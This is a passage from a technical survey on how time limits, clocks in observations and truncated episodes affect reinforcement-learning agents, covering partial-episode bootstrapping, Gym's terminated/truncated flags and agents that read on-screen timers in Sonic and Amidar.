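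Suppose, with invented numbers, that steady hopping earns 3 points per step, while a dive earns 4 points per step for 15 steps, after which the robot is too low to continue. With 15 steps left, diving earns 60 points and hopping earns 45. With 20 steps left, both earn 60. With 300 steps left, diving still earns 60, but hopping earns 900. The best plan is therefore to hop until 15 steps remain and then dive. The fall doesn't reduce the total because it comes after the last reward that counts.

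Leaping forward at the end is the right behaviour in a 300-step distance contest, but not for a robot that should keep walking. Pardo and colleagues note that the leap would have led to a fall and ended the episode if the simulation had continued. Under an indefinite objective with a discount factor of 0.99, the hypothetical dive is worth 56 points and steady hopping is worth 300.

An operator can't easily repair the policy by changing the clock. If the countdown continues past zero, the network receives inputs that did not occur in training. If the operator freezes the clock at 300, the robot will soon be hopping at full speed with a reading that occurred in training only at the start of an episode, when the robot was nearly still. The policy might still work, but its training doesn't ensure that. A robot that should keep walking shouldn't be given the clock in the first place, and for this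 case Pardo and colleagues use a different learning target instead.

### Deadlines written into the task

In Hopper, time matters only because the episode stops. Other tasks contain deadlines of their own, so whether a position is right can depend on when the agent is there. *Bellman’s Principle of Optimality in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Time-Varying Tasks* (Giuseppi and Pietrabissa, 2021) includes the time of each visit in the state so that an agent can follow a task that changes during an episode.

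In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) train agents on requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about where a system must be and when. One requirement is that a wheeled robot stay in one region from second 15 to second 20, reach another between seconds 33 and 35, and avoid obstacles along the way. Checking whether the robot has complied normally requires its whole path, which an agent that sees only the present doesn't have.

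They get round this by turning the requirement into a tube, a region of permitted states that moves and changes size over time. Any path that stays inside the tube satisfies the requirement. For a circular tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $\rho(t)$, the reward at state $x_t$ is

$$r_t = \kappa\,\bigl(\rho(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t)\rVert\bigr)$$

with $\kappa$ a positive scaling constant. The reward is positive inside the tube, highest at its centre and negative outside. The robot doesn't need to remember its path, but it does need to know the time, because the tube keeps moving. Jagabathula and colleagues therefore give the step number to both the policy network and the critic of soft actor-critic. Elapsed time is enough here because each mission has a fixed length.

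Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method in simulation. The robot completed its 35-second mission after about an hour of training. A spacecraft reached its targets while keeping its control input under a limit of 700, which an earlier controller based on explicit formulas exceeded. A cart had to swing a pole upright within five seconds and keep it balanced while visiting two places on schedule. The cart system briefly left the tube between seconds 10 and 12, then recovered. The method therefore gives no hard guarantee, and they acknowledge that even a short exit could cause a collision in safety-critical settings. They didn't train an agent without the clock, so their results don't show how much the clock contributes.

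*Timed reward machines* put the deadlines in the reward rule. A reward machine is a small set of states and transitions that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards based on it, for example first for collecting a passenger and then for delivering them. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks that the machine can reset and conditions on their values. In one example, a taxi must pick up its passenger before a clock passes 14 and gets more reward if it drives slowly. The agent also chooses how long to wait before each action.

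The agent's state combines its situation in the environment, the state of the machine and the clock readings. The clocks need to count only up to the largest number in the rules. Once the taxi has missed a deadline of 14, for example, it makes no difference whether the clock shows 15 or 50. This cap keeps the number of states finite, and Roy and colleagues prove that Q-learning then finds the best policy under its usual conditions. The number of states can still be large. In one version of the taxi task with whole-number clocks, 500 environment states became 127,500 combined states, though the agent visited only 910 of them.

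To learn faster, the agent reuses each experience for other clock readings. After a real move, it works out the reward it would have received with a slightly different reading or a different wait, and learns from those cases too. It can do this because the designer wrote the timing rules and the machine can evaluate them at any reading. This reuse addresses the inefficiency that Harada identified. In taxi and frozen-lake tasks, averaged over ten runs, it led to clearly higher returns and shorter episodes.

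If waits can be any length rather than whole steps, there may be no best policy. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, the agent must wait more than zero but less than one time unit, and waiting lowers the return. A shorter wait is therefore always better, and the return approaches 11.3 without reaching it. Similar plans with whole-number waits earn less than −3. Roy and colleagues look for policies whose return is within a chosen margin of the upper limit, and find them by considering waits very close to whole numbers.

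Their comparisons with other methods don't isolate the value of the clock. Agents using ordinary reward machines earned less, but they also couldn't choose to wait. In another test, the taxi had to wait at least 12 time units before the pickup and then meet two deadlines of 15 units each. An agent rewarded only for completing everything failed to learn the task reliably, while one rewarded for each stage succeeded. Both agents had the timing rules, so this result shows the benefit of intermediate rewards.

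### Random endings

As with the constant-probability resets described earlier, a clock is no use when the time already spent doesn't help predict the time left. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) restate an old example of this, a result about discounting, in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*. Suppose a run has no discounting but continues after each step with probability $\gamma$. It reaches the reward $n$ steps ahead with probability $\gamma^n$, so the reward adds $\gamma^n$ times its size to the expected total, as it would in an endless run with discount factor $\gamma$. The best policy therefore doesn't need to depend on the time.

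Other random endings do make elapsed time informative. If a run's length is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, the chance that the current step is the last rises from 1% on the first step to 2% on the 51st and 10% on the 91st. An agent that knows the elapsed time can act more boldly late in the run, even though it can't know exactly how much time remains.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues are mainly concerned with runs that end when the agent reaches a target. Their policies have no clock and don't need one, because the ending depends only on the state. The length of a run, $N$, still depends on how well the agent acts, and this affects learning. They show that the expected total reward is

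$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[N+1]\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho^\pi,\,a \sim \pi}[r(s,a)]$$

which is the average number of steps multiplied by the average reward per step, with $\rho^\pi$ describing how often the policy visits each state. The same factor for length appears in the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to increase the return. Many formulas leave it out, on the grounds that a constant factor only rescales the size of each update. But the factor changes as the agent improves.

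The effect was large in a version of the mountain car problem, where a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill and loses about a point per step. Typical runs shortened from about 10,000 steps to 100 during training, so leaving out the factor made the updates, relative to the correct gradient, about a hundred times larger at the end of training than at the start. The correct formulas performed significantly better on this problem. They also converged faster on a robot-arm reaching task, and about twice as fast on a 20-dimensional problem from molecular simulation. Ribera Borrell and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each formula and used plain gradient ascent so that a more elaborate optimiser wouldn't obscure the comparison. They leave integrating their correction into PPO to future work.

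## Bootstrapping at a cutoff that is not part of the task

A robot that should keep walking after training doesn't need a clock, because it will have no deadline once deployed. Short training episodes are still useful because resets give it more varied experience. But if the agent treats the time limit as a true ending, it learns that no more reward was available when it could have carried on. Pardo and colleagues propose *partial-episode bootstrapping*, which keeps the time limit and changes only the learning target for the last step. When the time limit truncates an episode, the agent adds its own estimate of the reward that would have followed to that target.

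### Adding back the missing reward

An endless return can be split at any step. If the software cuts a run off at step $T$, the return from step $t$ is the part the agent collected plus a discounted remainder:

$$G_t = G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\,G_T$$

The agent never observes $G_T$. But if its observations have the Markov property, the expected remainder depends only on the last state, so it equals that state's value. Averaging over all the runs that are in state $s$ at step $t$ therefore splits the value into two parts, as Pardo and colleagues show:

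$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{t:T}] + \gamma^{T-t}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[v_\pi(S_T)]$$

The cutoff can fall anywhere without changing the left-hand side. For one-step learning, the identity leads to the target

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

The clock-based target of the previous section drops the second term at the time limit, and this one keeps it.

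In a task that never ends and gives a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100 at every step. With 50 steps left before a cutoff, the agent collects a discounted 39.5, and the rewards after the cutoff add $0.99^{50} \times 100 = 60.5$. On the last step before the cutoff, it collects 1 and the later rewards add 99. One-step learning with the corrected target converges to the solution of $\hat v = 1 + 0.99\,\hat v$, which is also 100, whatever the time limit.

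If the agent treats each cutoff as an ending, the calculation made earlier for a 100-step limit gives this average target for any limit $T$:

$$1 + 0.99\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)\hat v$$

The mistake therefore works like a lower discount factor. With a 50-step limit, the effective factor is 0.970 and the estimate settles at 33.6. With a 300-step limit, the figures are 0.987 and 75.2. Short episodes bring the most variety, but they also distort the estimate the most.

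The corrected estimate converges slowly because the agent updates it using its own earlier estimates. If the estimate starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, each update removes a thousandth of the remaining error. The estimate comes within one point of 100 after about 4,600 updates, or 46 episodes of 100 steps.

### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO and similar algorithms look more than one step ahead. They train the policy on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The one-step estimate of the advantage is the surprise in the reward and the next value:

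$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat v(S_{t+1}) - \hat v(S_t)$$

*Generalised advantage estimation* adds up the later surprises too, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate uses only one step and relies heavily on the critic. At 1, the estimate is noisier and equals the whole observed return minus the critic's prediction.

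An ending affects this calculation in two places. The next value $\hat v(S_{t+1})$ should disappear only after a termination. The sum of later surprises should stop after either kind of ending, because the next step in memory belongs to another episode. *rl-triton* uses a separate flag for each place:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,(1 - d^{\text{term}}_t)\,\hat v(S_{t+1}) - \hat v(S_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,(1 - d_t)\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

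Here $d^{\text{term}}_t$ is 1 after a termination, and $d_t$ is 1 after a termination or a truncation. In pseudocode, for one agent's stored steps:

```
# obs[t]         what the agent saw at step t
# reward[t]      the reward that followed
# next_obs[t]    what came next, saved BEFORE any reset
# terminated[t]  1 if the task itself ended here
# truncated[t]   1 if something outside the task cut the run off here

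later = 0
for t from last_step down to 0:
    v_now  = critic(obs[t])
    v_next = critic(next_obs[t])
    delta  = reward[t] + gamma * (1 - terminated[t]) * v_next - v_now
    ended  = terminated[t] or truncated[t]
    later  = delta + gamma * lam * (1 - ended) * later
    advantage[t]    = later
    value_target[t] = later + v_now
```

If the agent reaches the goal on the step the limit expires, both flags are 1 and the code correctly adds no future value. The code also handles PPO's fixed-length chunks of experience, which often end mid-episode. In that case neither flag is set, and the chunk's last step bootstraps from the state that follows it.

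In the endless task, suppose the critic already has the right value, 100, and $\lambda$ is 0.95. With the correct flags, every surprise is zero. If the code uses a single flag for both places, the last step before a cutoff has a surprise of $1 - 100 = -99$. This error carries back to earlier steps, adding $-93$ to the advantage estimate one step earlier, $-54$ ten steps earlier and $-5$ fifty steps earlier. PPO then makes the actions taken in those steps less likely, however good they were.

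### Short training episodes and long runs

Pardo and colleagues first returned to the Two-Goal Gridworld, this time to learn the best policy without a deadline. They kept the three-step episodes and changed only the target at the cutoff. The agent learned to head for the larger goal from everywhere. Under the corrected target, a cell five moves from that goal is worth 43.1, more than twice the 19 available from stepping into the smaller goal next door. No training episode lasted five moves, but the updates joined steps from different episodes into a longer path. The agent needs this when the deadline is artificial, although it had misled the agent when the deadline was real.

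For simulated robots, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" removed Gym's built-in time limit and changed PPO's advantage calculation to bootstrap at the cutoff. The agents trained on Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d in 300-step episodes and were then tested in runs of up to a million steps. With this change, they scored significantly higher than standard PPO, including a version trained with the usual 1,000-step episodes. The paper is inconsistent about the training length, which is 300 steps in the experiment section but only 200 in the introduction's description of Hopper agents that could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

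The score in these tests was the discounted sum of rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward, the first 300 steps contribute 95% of that sum, so the score barely reflects whether the robot is still upright an hour later. The claim of two hours of hopping is more direct evidence of endurance, but it applies only to Hopper.

They also built the Infinite Cube Pusher, a task with no ending. A ball rolls on a walled floor and pushes a cube to a target. Each time the cube arrives, the agent earns 1 and the target moves to a new random position. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test runs lasted 1,000. The corrected agent performed far better than standard PPO. The standard agent's lower effective discount factor may explain the gap. A target 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 22% at 0.970, so the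 standard agent has far less to gain from pursuing it.

### Old experience and false goals

Many algorithms use *experience replay*, storing past steps in a *replay buffer* and learning from random samples of it. This lets an agent learn from the same step many times and stops it from forgetting rare events. Zhang and Sutton found in 2017 that a badly chosen buffer size can seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues argue that mishandled time limits cause much of this harm, because the stored cutoffs go out of date as the agent improves.

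"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" repeats one of Zhang and Sutton's tests, a maze-like grid with a fixed start and a fixed goal. Each step gives a reward of -1, episodes stop after 200 steps, and the agent acts at random 10% of the time. When cutoffs were recorded as endings, performance fell quickly as the replay buffer grew. With bootstrapping at the cutoff, the agent learned much faster on average over 30 runs, and the buffer size made almost no difference.

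The penalty of $-1$ per step makes this mistake especially harmful. A step into the goal has a target of $-1$, the highest possible, because no more penalties follow. If a step interrupted by the cutoff is recorded as an ending, its target is also $-1$, so the agent learns that the dead end where it ran out of time is as good as the goal. Until the agent finds the way out, one in every 200 stored steps has this false target, and a large buffer keeps supplying such steps long afterwards.

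The paper's text describes this experiment as undiscounted, but the results caption gives a discount factor of 0.99. The false goals appear under both settings.

### Legged robots and the 1,000-step limit

Rudin and colleagues needed the correction because each of their 4,096 simulated robots took only 24 steps between updates. A 1,000-step episode therefore spanned about 42 updates, and cutoffs could fall anywhere in a batch. They found that other PPO implementations often assume that environments never time out, or time out only on the last step of a batch, where the code bootstraps anyway.

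Their solution adds the critic's discounted prediction to the reward at a timeout, so the reward becomes $r + \gamma\hat v(s')$. Code with a single ending flag then computes the correct target. This correction produced the gain of roughly 10% to 20% in total reward mentioned earlier.

Andrychowicz and colleagues, who found no visible effect, used another rule for what they call "abandoned" episodes. They set the advantage of the final step to zero and its value target to the critic's current estimate, so the agent learns nothing from that step. Earlier steps still bootstrap from the last state in which the agent acted. The rule discards one reward per episode but does not need the observation that follows the last action.

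The choice of rule is unlikely to explain the missing effect. One of the five tasks, HalfCheetah, has no terminations, so every episode reached the limit and the rule always applied. The limit was 1,000 steps and the default discount factor was 0.99, so recording cutoffs as terminations is roughly equivalent to training with a discount factor of 0.989. That change was too small to detect when other settings were also changing.

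Rudin and colleagues did see a gain, though, even with the same arithmetic applying to their robots. Besides their longer training, the occasional large surprises at cutoffs may have contributed because they make the critic's targets noisy, but neither team tested this.

### How the software hid the distinction

For years, the usual interface made the mistake easy. In early versions of Gym, the single `done` flag meant only that the environment needed a reset. To find out why, the programmer had to look in a separate dictionary of extra information for an entry named `TimeLimit.truncated`, which the documentation didn't explain.

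Most users treated every `done` as a true ending, according to a Farama Foundation post explaining the change. In July 2022, the foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network). Only the tutorial for Google's TensorFlow Agents handled both terminations and truncations correctly. Google had noticed the problem, and its interface returned a discount factor instead of a flag. The factor was zero after a termination, which cancels the next value, and kept its usual value after a truncation.

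Gym's developers considered copying a design in which the environment returns a discount factor, and also considered a special `done` value that contained the reason the episode ended. They rejected both partly because old programs would have kept running without an error, so nobody would have been prompted to fix them. Returning a discount factor would also have put part of the learning algorithm into the environment. Version 0.26 therefore replaced `done` with separate `terminated` and `truncated` values, deliberately breaking existing code.

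The fix in a learning target is to replace `done` with `terminated`. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* changes `reward + (1-done) * gamma * next_value` to `reward + (1-terminated) * gamma * next_value`. The guide also offers a "simple migration", `done = terminated or truncated`, as good enough in many cases. That line is right for deciding when to reset, but if the program also uses this `done` in the target, the target again omits the next state's value when an episode is truncated.

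Some software still works this way. Popular PPO code has merged the two flags before computing advantages. PufferLib 3.0, a library for very fast simulation, has one flag per step and no way to supply a continuation value, according to the comparison with PufferLib in *rl-triton*. Users of such code can still correct the reward as Rudin and colleagues did if they know which episodes timed out.

### The observation lost at a reset

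The program needs the state to bootstrap from as well as both flags. Training code often runs many copies of an environment in parallel and resets each one as soon as its episode ends, so the next observation in memory is the first one of the new episode instead of the state needed for bootstrapping. This is why *rl-triton* relies on the calling program to supply the continuation value after a truncation.

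Suppose a racing car is at full speed in mid-lap, where its value is 100, and the software cuts the run off and puts the car back on the starting line, where its value is 90. A program that reads the next stored value gets a target of $1 + 0.99 \times 90 = 90.1$ instead of 100. This error is much smaller than the one from a target of 1, so it is harder to notice. The target of 90.1 would be right only if the car were also moved back to the starting line during deployment.

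The training software must save the true final observation before the environment resets and run the critic on it. Under partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent never experiences a transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next. Pardo and colleagues contrast this with an approach by White (2017), which joins episodes into one continuing task and varies the discount factor between them.

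### Where the correction goes wrong

If the deadline is real, the corrected target credits the agent with rewards it will never receive. In the Queue of Cars with a real limit of 12 steps, an agent that bootstraps past the limit acts as if it had unlimited time, so it always queues to avoid the risk of a crash. It then needs at least nine successful moves in 12 tries at even odds, which happens 7.3% of the time. An agent that always overtakes reaches the exit in time with probability 34%, and an agent that also observes the remaining time does at least as well.

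Showing the agent the clock doesn't fix this on its own. Gym has a tool that adds the current time step to the observation, but its standard time limit still marks the ending as a truncation. An agent trained with both sees the deadline but still bootstraps past it, from a time step at which it has never acted. The designer has to show the agent the remaining time and record the ending as a termination, as the Farama Foundation advises.

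The correction also relies on the critic's estimate of the last state's value. An error in that estimate reaches a state $k$ steps earlier multiplied by $\gamma^k$. At a discount factor of 0.99, 61% of the error reaches the start of a 50-step episode, 5% reaches the start of a 300-step episode, and almost none reaches the start of a 1,000-step episode.

The estimate is least reliable in states that the agent reaches only at the cutoff. An agent learns the value of a state by acting from it, and it never acts from the last one. For example, suppose an agent always starts at the same end of a corridor, moves forward one cell per step, receiving a reward of 1 each time, and stops after 50 steps. It has a separate value for each cell. The cell it reaches on the last step never gets an update, so it keeps its initial value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value of the starting cell is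 100. If the last cell's initial value is 0, the agent learns 39.5 for the starting cell, as if the cutoff were an ending. If the initial value is 500, it learns 342.

Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states enough for the agent to explore the states where episodes stop. A fixed start matters less for a hopping robot, because its posture at step 300 resembles postures from around step 100, and a neural network will give them similar values. It matters a lot if there is something new beyond the limit. A robot that always starts at the same point and never gets past 40 metres in training can't learn about a ditch at 50 metres, whether or not it bootstraps at the cutoff.

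Truncations that depend on where the agent goes, such as stopping a robot that strays out of bounds, carry a similar risk. The agent never acts from the states outside the boundary, so nothing corrects the critic's value estimates for them. If an estimate is too high, the agent learns to move towards the boundary.

Bootstrapping's dependence on familiar states can also be useful in training schemes that start the agent close to the goal and move the starting point further back as it improves. Pardo and colleagues suggest ending such an episode as soon as the agent reaches a state it knows well and bootstrapping from there, which saves repeating the rest of the route.

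### Running past the limit

When there is no critic to trust, a trainer can let the run continue. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* covers a case of this kind, in which a new critic learns from the observed returns of a policy that already imitates an expert. With nothing to bootstrap from, the runs continue from the nominal limit $T$ to a later step

$$T^{\text{ext}} = \left\lceil T + \frac{\ln\bigl(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\bigr)}{\ln \gamma} \right\rceil$$

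This is the earlier bound on the missing reward, solved for the number of steps, where $\tau$ is the largest error the trainer will accept in any return from before $T$.

In tests on 15 simulated robot tasks, critics trained on extended runs reached the target score with 10.4% fewer environment steps in total than critics trained on runs that stopped at the nominal limit. The shorter runs were not corrected for the cutoff, so the tests don't show whether extending runs works better than bootstrapping.

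Bootstrapping needs no extra steps but is affected by the critic's errors, while extension avoids those errors by running the episode for longer. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 1, extension takes the 459 extra steps worked out earlier for the car. That adds less than half to a 1,000-step episode, but it makes a 50-step episode ten times as long. At a discount factor of 0.999, extension takes about 6,900 extra steps. It is also impossible in some settings, such as when a laboratory is closing for the night. Both methods give the wrong answer if the deadline is part of the task.

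### What to bootstrap after a collision

Some events are part of the task but don't end it. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around an indoor track without human help. When the car hits a wall, a separate fixed controller reverses it away, and the learned policy resumes control a few seconds later. The reward is the car's speed minus a penalty for hitting a wall, and the recovery itself earns no reward.

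The common practice is to treat the collision as a termination, with a target of $r$. Another is to treat it as a timeout and bootstrap from the state after recovery, with a target of $r + \gamma\hat v(s_{\text{rec}})$. ReBound also uses the state after recovery, but discounts it by the time the recovery took. If that was $n$ steps, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma^{\,1+n}\,\hat v(s_{\text{rec}})$$

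On one simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average, and a car in no immediate danger of crashing had a value of about 26. With the timeout target, the future after a crash is worth 25.7, so a crash lowers the target only by the explicit penalty. With the termination target, that future is worth 0. With the reset-aware target it is worth 17.6, about 8 less than with the timeout target, because of the time lost to recovery. Honda and colleagues call the reward that the termination target leaves out a "hidden collision penalty". This penalty grows as recovery gets faster, because a shorter delay reduces the future reward by less.

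*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies both the reward and the bootstrapped value by a continuation probability that falls when the agent violates a constraint. This allows any degree of bootstrapping between full and none.

Honda and colleagues compared the three targets in simulation, with five training runs per track. They used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead and uses a critic to estimate the return after that. Full ReBound also subtracts a running average reward from each reward, which keeps the values from growing too large. The table gives the average total reward in tests that stopped at the first collision or after 500 steps.

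| Simulated track | Termination target | Timeout target | Reset-aware target alone | Reset-aware target with average reward subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack-Sim | 52.9 | 11.1 | 47.4 | 139.7 |
| MoscowRaceway | 136.3 | 84.5 | 130.6 | 234.8 |
| Oschersleben | 161.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 220.7 |

The timeout agent crashed in every test run. Like the Hopper that repeatedly dived and fell, it had learned that failure carried little penalty. The full method crashed in 3%, 30% and 33% of runs on the three tracks, and the termination agent in 70%, 87% and 73%.

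The reset-aware target alone did no better than the termination target on any track, and it did much worse on Oschersleben. Subtracting the average reward while keeping the termination target didn't help either, so the gain came from combining the reset-aware target with the subtraction. The reset-aware target describes the task more accurately, but it also requires the critic to predict much further into the future, which made learning unstable without the subtraction.

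The full method performed best even though the test episodes ended at a crash, which matches the termination agent's objective. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the critic. The termination target falls to almost zero just before a crash, and the network smoothed out this drop, losing precision where a fast driver needs it. The reset-aware target falls by only about a third, and the network fit it closely.

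On the real car, the full method averaged 2.0 metres per second with recoveries included, compared with 1.4 for the termination target, but the team trained each agent only once. The benefit also depended on the algorithm. With soft actor-critic, the method raised the score on two simulated tracks but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben, where the unmodified algorithm outscored every other agent in the table.

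The method assumes that the car can always drive away from a crash and that the recovery controller never changes. If a crash broke the steering, it would again count as a termination, with a target of $r$.

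## Agents that read the clock or score on the screen

Many agents learn video games from the pixels on the screen, and many games show a timer or a running score. An agent that learns from these images has a clock even if its designer didn't mean to supply one, and it will use the display if that raises its reward. The clearest example is the platform game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where reading the display helped agents on the levels they trained on but hurt them on new ones.

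### The Sonic scoreboard

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of generalisation based on three Sonic games, with 47 levels for training and 11 for testing. The test levels mostly reuse objects and textures from the training levels but arrange them differently. The agent earns reward for moving right, scaled so that reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 in total, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for finishing quickly. An episode ends when the agent finishes the level, loses a life or has played for 4,500 steps, about five minutes.

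Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the 47 levels until they earned a reward of 5,000, then measured their reward on the 11 unseen levels. To find out which parts of the screen the agents relied on, they used *saliency maps*, which highlight the regions of an image that most affect a network's output. The method comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It blurs a small patch of the frame and measures how much the output changes. If $u(I)$ is the list of numbers from which the network computes its action probabilities for frame $I$, and $I'$ is the same frame with one patch blurred, the saliency of that patch is

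$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I')\rVert^2$$

Repeating this across the screen produces the map.

In Sonic, saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with clouds and textures in the background. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, not the ground, the enemies or its own character, and it still reached a training reward of 5,000.

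They also trained agents on the full screen with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with NatureCNN, a standard small image network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA, a network that usually generalises better. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains were about two and three standard deviations.

### How a reading comes to stand for a place

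The timer in Sonic is useful to an agent because the game is nearly deterministic. The same actions lead to the same places at the same times, so a timer reading identifies a place in the level. If a player running at full speed reaches a pit after 12 seconds, an agent could learn to jump either when it sees the edge of the pit or when the timer shows 0:12. Both rules earn the same reward on that level, but the timer rule may be easier to learn because the digits always appear in the same spot, while edges look different across the game. On a new level with a pit at 17 seconds, an agent that learned the timer rule jumps over solid ground at 0:12 and falls into the pit at 0:17.

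Nichol and colleagues added some randomness to discourage memorised solutions. Each action has a one in four chance of starting one frame late. But a frame lasts only a sixtieth of a second and a late action doesn't postpone the ones after it, so the agent's position drifts only slightly. An agent can therefore still succeed by memorising a sequence of actions, without any on-screen display. Unlike a memorised sequence, a score rises with certain events in the level, so it tracks progress even when the agent falls behind schedule.

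It is less obvious how the scoreboard alone could work for 47 levels. The display looks the same at the start of every level, so the agent must begin each one the same way. It could run right and jump often, which earns some reward on most levels, and then adapt once the scores on different levels diverge. Training an agent on a blank screen would show how much of the 5,000 came from moves that work on any level rather than from reading the display.

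### What the black rectangle leaves open

The rectangle covered both the timer and the score, so the gain can't be attributed to the clock alone. Covering only one of them, or freezing one while the other ran normally, would separate their effects.

The gain was also small compared with the gap between training and test scores. NatureCNN scored 5,000 on the training levels and 1,052 on the test levels, and the rectangle closed 89 points of that gap, or about 2%, compared with about 3% for IMPALA. Most of the gap must have other causes. One may be the background, since clouds and scenery move left as the character moves right and therefore also track progress. The test levels may also be harder because the agent has never seen their layouts.

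The timer did carry some useful information. The completion bonus falls from 1,000 to zero over the 4,500 steps, so the value of a position depends on the time. The best action usually doesn't, because the bonus falls by the same 0.22 points at every step and hurrying is worth as much early as late, but it can near the step limit. Nichol and colleagues describe a level where the player has to go left for a while before the route continues to the right, which takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 steps. An agent with only 200 steps left would do better to stay where it is, and it needs the timer to tell how many steps remain.

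### Shared features and level-specific features

Song and colleagues used the Sonic case to motivate a general model. The agent's observation on level $\theta$ is

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\bigl(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the underlying state, $f$ produces the features that all levels share, such as the character, monsters and items, and $g_\theta$ produces features specific to one level, such as the background. The function $h$ combines them into an image. Every level has the same underlying states, rules and rewards, and only the picture changes. *Observational overfitting* occurs when an agent relies on $g_\theta$ and then fails on a level where it looks different.

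A linear example shows why training doesn't prevent this. Suppose the right action is $Ps$, a fixed matrix times the state. The agent sees the state twice, once as $W_c s$, which is the same transformation on every level, and once as $W_\theta s$, which is random for each level. Both matrices satisfy $W^{\mathsf T}W = I$, so either copy is enough to recover the state. With one training level, a policy can take a fraction $\alpha$ of its signal from the shared copy and the rest from the level-specific one:

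$$a = \alpha P W_c^{\mathsf T} W_c s + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^{\mathsf T} W_\theta s = Ps$$

Every value of $\alpha$ gives the right action in training. On a new level $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha)PW_\theta^{\mathsf T}W_{\theta'}s$, which averages to zero over random levels, so the agent's response shrinks to $\alpha Ps$ on average, with added noise. Only $\alpha = 1$ transfers, but the training reward doesn't favor it. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent can't remove the level-specific component. In longer experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

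Clouds and textures fit this model well, but a clock doesn't. The timer looks the same on every level, so by appearance it belongs to $f$. In the model, a policy that relies only on $f$ transfers perfectly, even if it uses a timer, because all levels have the same dynamics. If the best moment to jump is 12 seconds after the start on one level, it is 12 seconds after the start on all of them. The timer causes trouble in Sonic because the layouts differ, which the model rules out, so the right action at a given reading can change from level to level.

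Song and colleagues call their model simplified. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) suggests a view that fits the clock better, in which all the levels of a game are parts of one large environment and each level covers a different region of its states. The timer then shows the same reading in many states that call for different actions, so an agent that relies on the timer alone suffers from state aliasing, here because it ignores everything else.

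The difference matters in practice. A search for features that look different from level to level would find the clouds and miss the timer.

### The score in Amidar

The Sonic experiments changed what agents saw during training, whereas Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed the display while an already trained agent played Amidar. In this Atari game, which is similar to Pac-Man, the player must travel along every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. In saliency maps of the agent, the displayed score was often as prominent as the player's character.

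They proposed two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with higher reward. Or, because Amidar is deterministic, it might have built a lookup table that links each score to an action, using the score to track its progress along its usual route. To test whether the agent depended on the score, they altered it in four ways using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher change the game's internal state.

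| Intervention | What the score display did |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | Changed to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | Showed one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Decremented | Started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step |

The agent depended on the displayed score. All four changes to it altered the agent's total reward over the first 1,000 steps, averaged across 50 samples, usually because the agent died early. Atrey and colleagues identify the two displays that put scores out of order as the damaging ones.

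More than one explanation fits the losses. A network that had learned to associate high scores with reward would also receive misleading input, and no network encounters a falling score in normal play. A strict lookup table should do worst with the fixed score, because it would choose the same action for the whole game. The damage from out-of-order scores suggests instead that the agent combined the score with what it saw in the maze, though the experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

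Under every intervention, the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in normal play. Atrey and colleagues also tested whether larger changes in saliency accompanied larger changes in reward. For maps that measure the effect of removing whole objects, the correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. They call these correlations insignificant for all interventions but one, but their results table lists very small p-values for three of the four. The relationship is weak either way, since even the largest correlation accounts for under 8% of the variation.

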